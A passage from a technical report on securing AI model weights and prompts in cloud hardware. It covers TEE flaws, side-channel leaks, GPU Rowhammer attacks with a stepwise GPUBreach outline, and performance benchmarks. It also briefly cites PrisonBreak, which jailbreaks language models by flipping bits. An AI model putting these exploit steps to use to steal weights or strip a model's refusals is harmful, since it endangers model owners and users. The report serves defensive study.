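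KVM keeps a pointer that the processor uses to find each virtual machine's page table. Some hosts let a virtual machine run another one inside it. If a reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM did not restore the outer machine's pointer, which was left pointing to a page that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused the page, the researchers' virtual machine could fill it with entries pointing anywhere in the server's memory. A 2022 security fix had introduced the bug.

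The flaw affects only AMD servers that allow virtual machines inside virtual machines. The Linux maintainers merged a fix on 2 November, and DigitalOcean patched its servers without any action by customers. Nobody has reported an attack outside research. Linux's team rates the flaw 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 and counted denial of service as its only effect. Red Hat's score looks too low given what the researchers were able to read.

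If another customer on that server had kept model weights in an ordinary virtual machine, the weights could have been among the 127 GB. If the virtual machine had used SEV-SNP, the intruder should have found only ciphertext, and the RMP should have blocked any attempt to change it. The host's own secrets would have been exposed in either case.

The protection might not have lasted, though. On their own server, the researchers also wrote 32 bytes of their choice into the running host kernel. An intruder who can do that may be able to take over the hypervisor, which is all the access that BreakFAST and Staleus require. Nobody has demonstrated such a chain, but the possibility makes firmware updates for SEV-SNP important even to a customer who trusts the provider completely.

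### Intel TDX

In Intel's design, which has no equivalent of the PSP at its root, code signed by Intel runs on the main cores and checks how the UEFI has configured the machine. XCA says that Staleus doesn't apply to TDX for this reason, but leaves open whether Intel's processors have flaws like the one behind BreakFAST.

Schlüter and colleagues meant to study both Intel and AMD, but gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published the source code of some PSP firmware and of its new startup software, which the team used to find where the guest context page stores the debug bit. The long list of attacks on AMD is therefore partly a result of AMD's openness, and is weak evidence about which product is safer. Google's Project Zero reviewed TDX and found no weakness that a malicious UEFI could use, but also complained about missing specifications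 and source code.

TDX has also had serious software flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported "critical flaws in Intel TDX software" among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed that November. De Meulemeester and colleagues enabled debug mode and forged attestation on TDX, as the ETH Zurich team did on AMD, but they needed an interposer.

### Refusing unpatched machines

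Customers can't install these fixes themselves, and a provider may be slow to install them or may dishonestly leave a vulnerable version in place. So the customer needs a way to check which version a server is running and to withhold the key if that version is too old.

SEV-SNP's attestation reports contain version numbers for the PSP's firmware and the processor's microcode, which AMD calls TCB values, after the trusted computing base. The signing key depends on these versions, so old firmware shouldn't be able to sign a report that claims to come from new firmware. A key server can set a minimum for each number. For the EPYC 9005 series, AMD's bulletins gave these:

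| Flaw | Minimum in the attestation report |
|---|---|
| Fabricked | TCB[SNP] ≥ 0x5 |
| BreakFAST (bulletin of May 2026) | TCB[TEE] ≥ 0x2 |
| Staleus | None listed |

Microcode fixes work the same way. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode versions that fix another flaw a host could use to attack a confidential virtual machine.

The missing minimum value for Staleus is inconvenient. AMD fixed Staleus in the same firmware packages as Fabricked and BreakFAST, so a server that meets the other two minimums probably has the fix, but the bulletin contains no advice to rely on that. A fix only in the UEFI would be worse, because SEV-SNP doesn't measure the UEFI and the attacker can replace it. This is also why the PSP has to enforce the lock that Fabricked removes.

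Customers also learn about flaws late. AMD had Fabricked fixes ready for server makers between late November and mid-December 2025, but did not publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026. During those months, customers had no public reason to raise the minimum. Schlüter and colleagues point out that this delay is hard to avoid because someone has to tell the cloud providers first so that they can install the patch, and in this threat model the providers are the suspected attackers.

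Once a flaw is public, a key server that rejects unpatched machines may refuse keys to most of the servers the model's owner rents. If the provider needs another month to update them, the owner must either run the model on vulnerable machines or stop using them for it. The owner can reduce this problem by agreeing on patch deadlines in the contract and keeping the most valuable weights on a smaller group of servers that the provider updates first.

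Raising the minimum also affects only future key releases. A server that has already loaded the weights still has them in memory, so the owner has to shut down unpatched servers as well as refuse them new keys.

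## Experiments that steal or corrupt a model through side effects

The attacks on AMD and Intel processors break the isolation around a model. Other researchers have targeted the model itself, or its users' prompts, through side effects of running it. These side effects include bus traffic, the order of memory accesses, the sizes of network packets and electrical disturbance between memory cells.

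### Rebuilding a model from what leaks out

The Hermes attack, published in 2021, copied models by recording PCIe traffic between the main processor and the GPU. GPUs didn't encrypt this traffic at the time, so the weights were readable. Interpreting the recording was the hard part, because NVIDIA doesn't document the format of the GPU's commands. The researchers worked out enough of the format to recover each network's structure and weights, and their copies had the same accuracy as the originals.

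Hermes tested only small image classifiers: a network for handwritten digits, a VGG and a ResNet. Even the largest standard VGG has under 150 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than a trillion-parameter language model. But size isn't the main obstacle to scaling up the attack, because someone who records the bus while a server loads a model's weights captures all of them. Encrypting the bus, as NVIDIA's confidential mode does, stops the attack.

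HyperTheft (2024) targets models inside a TEE and, like TEE.fail, exploits deterministic memory encryption. The host can't decrypt the weights, but it can see which ciphertexts change and which repeat as the model runs. The researchers trained a second neural network to turn these patterns into weights that behave like the victim model's but don't match them exactly.

HyperTheft's victim models were also far smaller than current language models. Scaling up looks harder for this attack, because the second network has to generate all the weights. The attack also monitors the main processor's memory, while large language models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs.

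### What packet sizes reveal about a conversation

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. A chatbot that streams its answer sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it. If every packet carries one token and 50 bytes of overhead, packets of 53, 52 and 56 bytes contain tokens of three, two and six characters. The gaps between packets also show how long the model took to produce each token or group.

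In 2025, Microsoft researchers used both signals in an attack called Whisper Leak. They trained a classifier to pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, money laundering, from other encrypted traffic. It was highly accurate for most of the 28 language models they tested. An internet provider could carry out this attack, since the attacker only needs to watch the connection. The classifier recognises a topic it was trained on but doesn't recover the words.

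A service can pad its packets to random lengths, send tokens in batches or add dummy packets. The researchers found that each of these defenses made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Running the model in a TEE doesn't help, because the attacker sees the packets after they leave the TEE.

### How a tokenizer leaks prompts from inside a TEE

Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into tokens, usually on the main processor. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this step can reveal a whole prompt even when the processor and the GPU both use TEEs. The tokenizer looks up pieces of text in two tables. The host can't read the tables, but it can find out which 64-byte blocks of memory the tokenizer accesses, and in what order.

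Suppose a prompt contains the word "cat". The tokenizer first looks up c, a and t in its vocabulary table. It then looks up the pairs c+a and a+t in a second table, which lists the pairs it may join and their priority. If it next looks up ca+t, it has joined c and a. Each entry keeps the same address until the program restarts, so a host that has the addresses can follow these lookups and reconstruct the prompt. The host can find the addresses by sending its own prompts.

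An earlier attack, TDXRay, did this on Intel TDX. Lee and colleagues report that it reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the original text for several model families.

#### Hiding the lookups

The standard defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which disguises a program's memory accesses. In one version, square-root ORAM, the program shuffles the table's N entries together with √N dummy entries in a secret order. The first time the program needs an entry, it fetches the entry from its shuffled position and keeps a copy in a small private store. If it needs the same entry again, it uses the copy and fetches a dummy from the table. It also reads through the whole private store each time, so an observer learns nothing from those accesses either.

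The host therefore sees a new, random-looking address for every lookup. But the program has to reshuffle everything after √N lookups. With a table of 100,000 entries, that happens after 316 lookups, and a long prompt needs far more than that.

Earlier versions of this defence were too slow for a chatbot. The TDXRay team measured slowdowns of 53 to 369 times with another kind of ORAM. Lee and colleagues tuned that ORAM until the tokenizer was 19.3 times slower than normal, but users still waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of an answer. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't watch its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower, because GPUs are bad at long chains of branching decisions.

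Because a tokenizer's tables never change while the service is running, OTRO can keep several copies of each table on the server, shuffled differently, and reshuffle a used copy while the others handle lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks so the GPU can start on one chunk while the processor tokenizes the next.

The researchers tested OTRO on a TDX server with an H100 GPU. For prompts of realistic length, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B started answering as quickly as without the defence. The researchers also tested the smaller Gemma-3-4B but don't list it with these models, probably because a small model finishes each chunk too quickly to hide the extra work. The main overhead is the memory and processor time that the extra copies use.

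The host can still see how long the prompt is. A service can obscure this by rounding prompts up to a few standard lengths.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

The Rowhammer attack changes data instead of observing it. A memory chip stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The chip has to activate a whole row to read any bit in it, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. This is normally harmless because the chip refreshes the charge in every row many times a second. But if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even though the program never accessed that row.

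Researchers have known since 2014 that repeatedly accessing one row of ordinary computer memory can flip bits in nearby rows, an attack called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory.

The most sensitive cell the attackers found flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row. They could make about 393,000 activations in one memory bank during the 23 milliseconds between refreshes. The memory has a built-in defence that tracks up to 16 frequently used rows per bank and refreshes their neighbours early. To overwhelm it, the attackers added decoys and divided their activations equally among 24 rows. That left about 16,400 activations for each row, only a third more than the most sensitive cell required.

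Hammering each bank for 30 hours produced eight bit flips across four banks. The same method produced none on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

### One flipped bit in a model's weights

Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a model. The team attacked five image classifiers that stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. Five of the 16 bits hold the exponent, and changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates the rest of the calculation. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.3% to 0.08% on a test with 1,000 categories, where random guessing would score 0.1%.

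Two other flips hit less significant bits and had almost no effect. The published figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. But on average, eight attempts were enough to cause nearly the full damage.

In this experiment, the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker freed the piece of memory containing the weak cell, and the memory manager assigned it to the victim's program, which stored its weights there. Under a different memory manager, it would be harder for the attacker to get the victim's data into that piece of memory.

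An owner would soon notice a classifier that gets everything wrong, and could detect a changed weight with a checksum. More selective damage could be harder to notice. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper whose team included all three GPUHammer researchers, describes jailbreaking language models (making them answer requests they should refuse) with at most 25 chosen bit flips.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

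In April 2026, three follow-ups to GPUHammer became public: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. They attack the GPU's page tables, which control what memory a program can reach.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, hammered six banks of an A6000 and found 34 flips, nine of them in useful positions. Their attack works like this:

1. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the GPU and finds a row with a weak cell.
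2. The attacker uses up the space for existing page tables, so that the driver has to create a new one, and arranges for it to land on the weak row.
3. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows. One bit flips in a page-table entry, which now points somewhere else, for example 16 MB away.
4. If the new location belongs to the attacker, the attacker frees it and gets the driver to put another page table there. If not, the attacker rearranges the memory and tries again.
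5. The attacker can now edit one of their own page tables, and with it reach all of the GPU's memory.

Once the attacker has found a suitable cell, these steps take less than 20 seconds. The team used the attack to read a language model's weights from a running server. Copying all 48 GB of GPU memory takes more than ten seconds, which is fast enough to steal weights that stay there for days. Short-lived secrets were harder to steal. The team recovered an encryption library's private key, which is in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

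They also sabotaged models without changing the weights, so a checksum on the weights would not detect the attack. They reduced five image classifiers to about 0.1% accuracy by altering a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic.

#### Reaching the main processor

A page-table entry on the GPU can also point to the computer's main memory. Many computers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. When the IOMMU is on, a compromised GPU can reach only the areas the driver shares with it.

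GPUBreach gets around this through a message queue in the shared area. Each message includes a count of its pieces, which the driver uses without checking. The driver's buffer holds 16 pieces, so when the attacker changes the count to 17, the driver writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites some of its own pointers. The attacker can then use those pointers to write four bytes anywhere in the operating system's kernel, which is enough to give their program full administrator (root) rights. GPUBreach assumes that the attacker has already learned the relevant kernel addresses through another leak. NVIDIA could block this step by making the driver check the count first.

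GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare how many flips each attack found on the A6000:

| Attack | What the flip corrupts | Flips per bank | Access to main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Model weights | 2.0 | Not attempted |
| GeForge | Page directory, one level above the page table | 2.2 | Only with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | Page table | 5.6 | Even with the IOMMU on |
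| GDDRHammer | Page table | 94.8 | Only with the IOMMU off |

Total bit flips can give a different impression because the teams hammered different amounts of memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 202 flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

Accounts also differ on how much control GDDRHammer gives an attacker. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, it does not provide a root shell, while Lin and colleagues classify it as a full system compromise. GDDRHammer's developers describe gaining read and write access to all of the processor's memory. An attacker with that access could probably become root, so the disagreement matters little in practice.

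### How much error-correcting memory helps

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both assume the owner has turned off the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC), and NVIDIA recommends turning it on. On these cards, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers leave ECC off by default.

With ECC on, the GPU appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different bit, so the GPU flips that fourth bit too and keeps using the corrupted data.

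Attacks that find a few bit flips per bank almost never produce two in the same 16 bytes. GPUThor, published in September 2026, produces far more flips. Lin and colleagues found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so they didn't have to treat decoys and real targets equally. They also found that the GPU merges repeated requests from the same group of threads, and avoided this by spreading the requests over several groups. Together, these changes let them activate the target row 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

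On four banks of an A6000 with ECC off, GPUThor caused 57,247 bit flips, compared with 22 when the team used GPUHammer's method. ECC would have corrected nearly all of them, because only 53 blocks of 16 bytes contained two flips.

The few it can't correct are enough for an attack. In a separate run with ECC on, the team got 94 detected but uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one undetected triple flip. They used both kinds to become root:

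- **Double flips:** The GPU detects the error and stops every program, but only after about 10 milliseconds. The attacker needs less than one millisecond to take over the host, provided that the IOMMU is off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in usable positions.
- **The triple flip:** The GPU doesn't stop, so the attacker can continue with the GPUBreach method, even with the IOMMU on.

Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. ECC therefore slows the attack. It also gives an administrator a warning, because the GPU counts corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

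### Which cards are affected

GPUThor worked on all four workstation cards it targeted, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The team found no bit flips on seven other models or groups of models, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

Frontier developers mostly run their models on data-centre GPUs that use a different type of memory, HBM. GPUHammer and GPUThor tested two HBM cards, the A100 and A30, and found no bit flips on either. This is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that the hammering patterns they tried didn't work. Better patterns raised the count on the A6000 from eight flips to tens of thousands in little more than a year. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the GPU generations that may be affected.

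### What a TEE stops

NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns each GPU to a single confidential virtual machine. Lin and colleagues expected the mode to block GPUHammer because another customer can't place data next to the victim's.

Any program with access to the GPU can carry out GPUBreach, so the attack doesn't need a second customer. Lin and colleagues list its effect in confidential mode as unknown. An owner who lets customers run their own code in the same virtual machine as the model therefore can't assume that confidential mode protects the weights from that code. Remote attestation wouldn't reveal such an attack, because the startup measurements would stay the same.

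| Attack | Effect of running the model in a TEE |
|---|---|
| Reading weights from PCIe traffic | Stopped, if the GPU has a confidential mode that encrypts the bus |
| Inferring weights from encrypted memory | Still possible where the host can read the ciphertext |
| Guessing topics from packet sizes and timing | No effect |
| Reading prompts from tokenizer lookups | Still possible without a defence such as OTRO |
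| Rowhammer by another customer | Stopped, because customers don't share a GPU |
| Rowhammer by a program in the same virtual machine | Unknown |

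## Benchmarks of what the protection costs

A TEE slows a model down, mainly because the processor and the GPU have to encrypt what they send each other. An owner will hardly notice losing 2% of a server's output, but one who loses 40% needs two-thirds more servers for the same traffic and may well switch the protection off. Published benchmarks include losses of both sizes, sometimes on the same chip.

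### Comparing like with like

A fair benchmark runs the same model on the same machine with the same requests, once with protection on and once with it off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Daniyal Khan, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai, comes close to this. The three researchers kept the same disks and GPUs and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the Intel TDX protection around the virtual machine.

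Small oversights can cause errors larger than the performance loss being measured. In one early test, a job that really loses 2% appeared to lose 16%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, the machine was rebooted before every run. Confidential mode also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers to prevent timing side channels, which can make a standard timing function return negative durations.

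Reported percentages also need checking, because papers may divide by different figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured 1,459 tokens per second without protection and 1,239 with it. The paper reports a 17.7% gap because it divides by the protected figure. Dividing by the unprotected figure, the usual way to express a loss, gives 15.0%.

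### Hopper GPUs and ordinary processors

*Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from ETH Zurich, tested Llama2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5%. The loss shrank with longer prompts and with larger batches (groups of requests that the GPU handles together). Sending commands and data to the GPU takes roughly the same time for each step, so a step with more arithmetic loses a smaller share of its time. The protected and unprotected runs used different Azure machine types, so the comparison is less tightly controlled than the one on Blackwell.

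The ETH Zurich team also ran models without a GPU. Recent Intel server processors have a built-in unit for matrix arithmetic, and a model running on one of them inside SGX or TDX lost less than 10% of its throughput. The virtual machine itself caused part of the TDX loss, about 2 to 5% of throughput. Spreading the model over two processors raised the TDX loss to between 12 and 24%, partly because the TDX software did not apply settings for which processor's memory to use. Llama2 70B needed both processors and missed the team's target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is about normal reading speed.

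An H100 is much faster than a processor but costs more per hour. At the cloud prices the team used, each token cost up to twice as much on the protected H100 when few requests were batched together. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. A processor-only TEE could therefore suit a small model with few users, but not a frontier model. The researchers also considered processors more secure than the H100 because they encrypt their memory, but the interposer attacks have weakened that argument. Intel partly funded the study and supplied hardware.

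Other tests on Hopper chips found much larger losses. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, measured a loss of 15% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% on a 30-billion-parameter one. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 and measured a throughput loss of 63% at a batch size of 1 and 35% at a batch size of 64. The chips and model sizes are too similar to explain losses ranging from 4% to 63%.

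A modest loss of capacity can also cause long waits when a server is nearly full. With the larger of the two Anonym models, the protected server reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests and the unprotected one at about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

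### Eight B200 GPUs

Khan and colleagues found nearly as wide a range on a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs, and traced most of it to software.

| Workload | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software | 1 | About 0 to 0.6%; up to 6.5% with other prompt and answer lengths |
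| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% |

The headline figure of 1 to 3% overhead applies to patched software that mostly generates long answers. The overhead is proportionally higher for short answers because processing the prompt, which involves heavy traffic between the GPUs, makes up more of the total work.

Differences of one or two percentage points mean little unless the researchers repeated the test. The same eight-GPU setup lost 1.1% in one single-run test and 4.8% in another. The figures of 1.5%, 2.8% and 3.6% are more reliable because each comes from five runs with protection and five without.

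NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server, also with patched software. It ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the loss against the fastest unprotected setup may be larger.

NVIDIA and Confidential.ai both benefit from low overhead figures. Khan and colleagues published both good and bad results and describe their settings in enough detail to repeat the tests. But they measured only speed. They assume the security guarantee holds, even though interposers defeat its detection of replayed memory.

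### What one command costs

The main processor sends the GPU commands, each of which starts a calculation such as a matrix multiplication. Khan and colleagues timed these commands on one B200, using a small test program and no serving software. Protection increased the time to send a command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

They then combined commands to imitate a language model producing one token for each of eight users. The imitation uses 181 commands, with five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers and a final one that scores the possible next tokens. In one test, the processor sent every command separately. In the other, it recorded the whole sequence once as a "CUDA graph", which the GPU can replay after a single command.

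| One decoding step | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs |
| One graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs |

Protection makes the step 2.4 times as long with separate commands but lengthens it by less than 4% with a graph, so the arithmetic itself must run at almost full speed.

The researchers reduce this to a simple rule:

extra time per step = number of commands × 12 µs

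The rule predicts a rise of 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds for Khan and colleagues' own test program, only 58% of the 3,714 they measured. They call 12 microseconds a floor but do not explain the difference.

Copying the finished tokens back to the processor can't explain the slowdown, because the graph version does this too and loses only 89 microseconds in total. Lost overlap doesn't fully explain it either. Without protection, the processor sends new commands while the GPU is still working on earlier ones, which hides nearly all of the sending time. If protection ended this overlap completely, the step would take 2,500 microseconds for the GPU's work plus 181 × 15.7 = 2,842 for the commands, or 5,342 in total, which is still about 1,000 less than the measured time.

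So the commands in the full step must have taken at least 21 microseconds each, longer than the ones timed in isolation. This is plausible because a real matrix multiplication may need more setup than a minimal test command. Other measurements are also higher than 15.7 microseconds. Khan and colleagues found about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs belonged to one protected group. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured 26 microseconds on a B300, compared with 7.4 without protection. When the processor waited for each result, the times were 55 microseconds with protection and 14 without.

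The rule is therefore good for estimating the minimum overhead of protection. It also shows why graphs help so much, since they remove nearly all the separate commands.

### Why ordinary serving software loses a third

Serving software rarely records a whole step as one graph. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, splits the recording at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step, according to Khan and colleagues. With eight users, protection cut its output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, adding 2.28 milliseconds to each step. At 12 microseconds per command, that increase corresponds to 190 commands, close to the 185 they expected. They present this as confirming the rule, but the rule failed to account for 42% of the rise in their own test program, so its close fit to vLLM may be partly luck.

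In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, another confidential computing company, explain vLLM's loss differently. They tested a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, and throughput fell by 26%. Nearly all the extra time appeared in six small copies per step from the processor to the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32, but rewriting those copies barely helped.

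Changing the schedule did help. vLLM normally starts preparing the next step while the last step's tokens are still being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, copies within one program run one at a time, and the processor has to wait for copies that would otherwise run in the background, so trying to overlap the work loses time. When Yin and Wang turned this overlapping off, protected throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 without protection, which cut the loss in throughput from 21% to 9%.

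Khan and colleagues found the same problem in SGLang, another serving program. Their Qwen3-8B test lost 39% because the GPU sat idle while the scheduler waited for tokens. The patch moves the waiting to a separate worker thread so the scheduler can continue.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different workloads. With eight users, each step is short, so slow commands take up a large share of it. Steps are long with 128 users, and poor scheduling wastes more time than slow commands do. Differences in software also help explain the wide range of results on Hopper, although none of those studies tested this directly.

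Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their performance to the protection. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, because the arithmetic got faster while the encrypted path did not. A loss measured on one generation therefore may not hold for the next.

### Why training costs more

During training, the GPUs in a server constantly combine partial results using an operation called an all-reduce, in which each GPU contributes a list of numbers and every GPU receives the sum. A training step processes whole batches of text at once, so the GPUs exchange far more data than they do when a model generates text. During generation, they exchange results for only one new token per user at each step, and that traffic fits into the time each GPU spends reading weights from its memory.

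On Blackwell, this traffic crosses encrypted NVLink connections. Khan and colleagues found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11 to 18% and increased the time for a small write from one GPU to another from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They report a 10% loss of bandwidth for an all-reduce, but the drop in their figures, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, is 16%.

They attribute the whole training slowdown to this encrypted traffic. Verma and Drean, who work for the confidential inference company Tinfoil, have evidence that encryption is only part of the cause. Protection made each small exchange take 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell GPUs, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper GPUs, which leave NVLink unencrypted. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Blackwell's confidential mode also turns off multicast, a feature that lets the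 switches between the GPUs add up the GPUs' numbers. The switches can't read the encrypted numbers, so the GPUs have to add them instead.

The two teams' training results are easiest to compare as extra time for the same amount of work:

| Training run on eight GPUs | Source | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts, B200 | Khan and colleagues | 11% |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers, B200 | Khan and colleagues | 13% |
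| The same model, 8-bit numbers, B200 | Khan and colleagues | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights, H200 | Verma and Drean | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights, B300 | Verma and Drean | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, small add-on only, B300 | Verma and Drean | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B, small add-on only, H200 | Verma and Drean | 48% |

Khan and colleagues' summary figure of 10 to 13% leaves out their 8-bit run, but this matters little because that run was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so there is little reason to choose it. In Verma and Drean's tests, training only a small add-on slowed down the most because it involves less arithmetic but almost as much coordination.

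Verma and Drean each ran every configuration once per mode, and they used different training software and models, so the gap between their results may come from tuning. A developer planning protected training on one server should probably allow 10 to 30% more time, and test its own software before counting on 10%.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a far larger slowdown. Training on four protected GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as without protection. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for this encryption, so the study's figure is much too high for current chips.

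Their count of encrypted messages is still useful. In a common type of all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the sum around it. With n GPUs, this takes n − 1 steps to add the pieces up and n − 1 more to distribute the result. Each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another at every step, so it performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, which is 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the time for their largest model from about 42 times the unprotected time to three times.

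### Training across several servers

Frontier models train on thousands of GPUs in many servers, but there appears to be no public benchmark of protected training on even two servers. Khan and colleagues excluded traffic between servers from their tests, as did Yin and Wang.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, without involving the main processors. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go from the first GPU to its server's main processor, across the network to the other server's main processor, and on to the second GPU, with bounce buffers and encryption at both ends. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for the indirect route, against 40 for the direct one.

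Suppose two servers have to exchange one 16-bit number for each weight of a 70-billion-parameter model, or 140 GB. This takes 3.5 seconds at 40 GB per second and 47 seconds at 3 GB per second. The actual delay may be shorter, because engineers can overlap some of the transfer with other work and use several connections at once. Still, the 10 to 13% overhead measured inside one server is a poor basis for estimating how much protection would slow a large training run.

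Newer hardware may help in two ways. Direct device access, which NVIDIA calls TEE-I/O, could let GPUs and network cards exchange data inside the protected area, though Khan and colleagues note that their system doesn't yet support it. A protected group of 72 GPUs, as in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, would also keep more traffic off the network. In its marketing, NVIDIA promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" for the Rubin generation, but it gives no measurements.

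### Attestation and start-up

Khan and colleagues also left out the time needed to start and attest a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time step at start-up that adds no delay to individual requests. Even a minute's delay at start-up would hardly matter for a server that then runs for weeks, but it would matter more for a service that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

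Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load the weights of GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, into a protected B300 with vLLM's standard loader. A loader that split the work among eight workers, each with its own encrypted channel, took 8.4 seconds once it had prepared the workers. They do not give an unprotected time for either loader, so these figures show how much better software can reduce loading time but not how much protection adds to it.

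### Encryption without a TEE

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but it is still thousands of times slower than unencrypted inference. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several GPUs, took 241 seconds to produce the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B on one B200. The same GPU needs 0.02 seconds without encryption, so encryption makes it about 12,000 times slower. With eight GPUs, *Cerium* took 43 seconds.

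Noise builds up in the ciphertexts as the server computes on them, and the server has to refresh them before the noise destroys the data. These refreshes add to the overhead, and a single prompt required 5,890 of them.

Researchers are making such systems more practical. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program that runs all 32 layers of that model on a single H100. The program accepts a prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, and the model is tiny compared with frontier models.

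Fan and colleagues' system encrypts the user's prompt so that the server can't read it, but leaves the model's weights unencrypted. It therefore protects the prompt from the model's operator but would not hide an owner's weights from a cloud host.

Multi-party computation divides each secret between two or more servers. With two servers, a user can share a number x by sending a random number r to one and x − r to the other. Each share looks random by itself. The servers can add shared numbers without talking to each other, but for multiplications and more complicated functions they have to exchange messages or use keys prepared in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) applies this method to language models, with one Blackwell workstation GPU for each of two servers, and its main tests process one 128-token input at a time. Its security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol. The user doesn't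 have to trust a chip maker, but does have to trust that the two operators won't pool their shares.

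## Outside reviews of private AI services in operation

Companies that run AI models for others can normally read every prompt they receive. Many promise their business customers zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. Apple, Meta, Google and some smaller companies go further by offering services in which the operator should be technically unable to read a request. Outsiders have tested both kinds of promise.

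### Promises not to keep prompts

A customer can't see what a provider stores, but *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an indirect test by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake passwords. Each secret appeared in a single prompt, so any use of it showed that some person or program had read that prompt.

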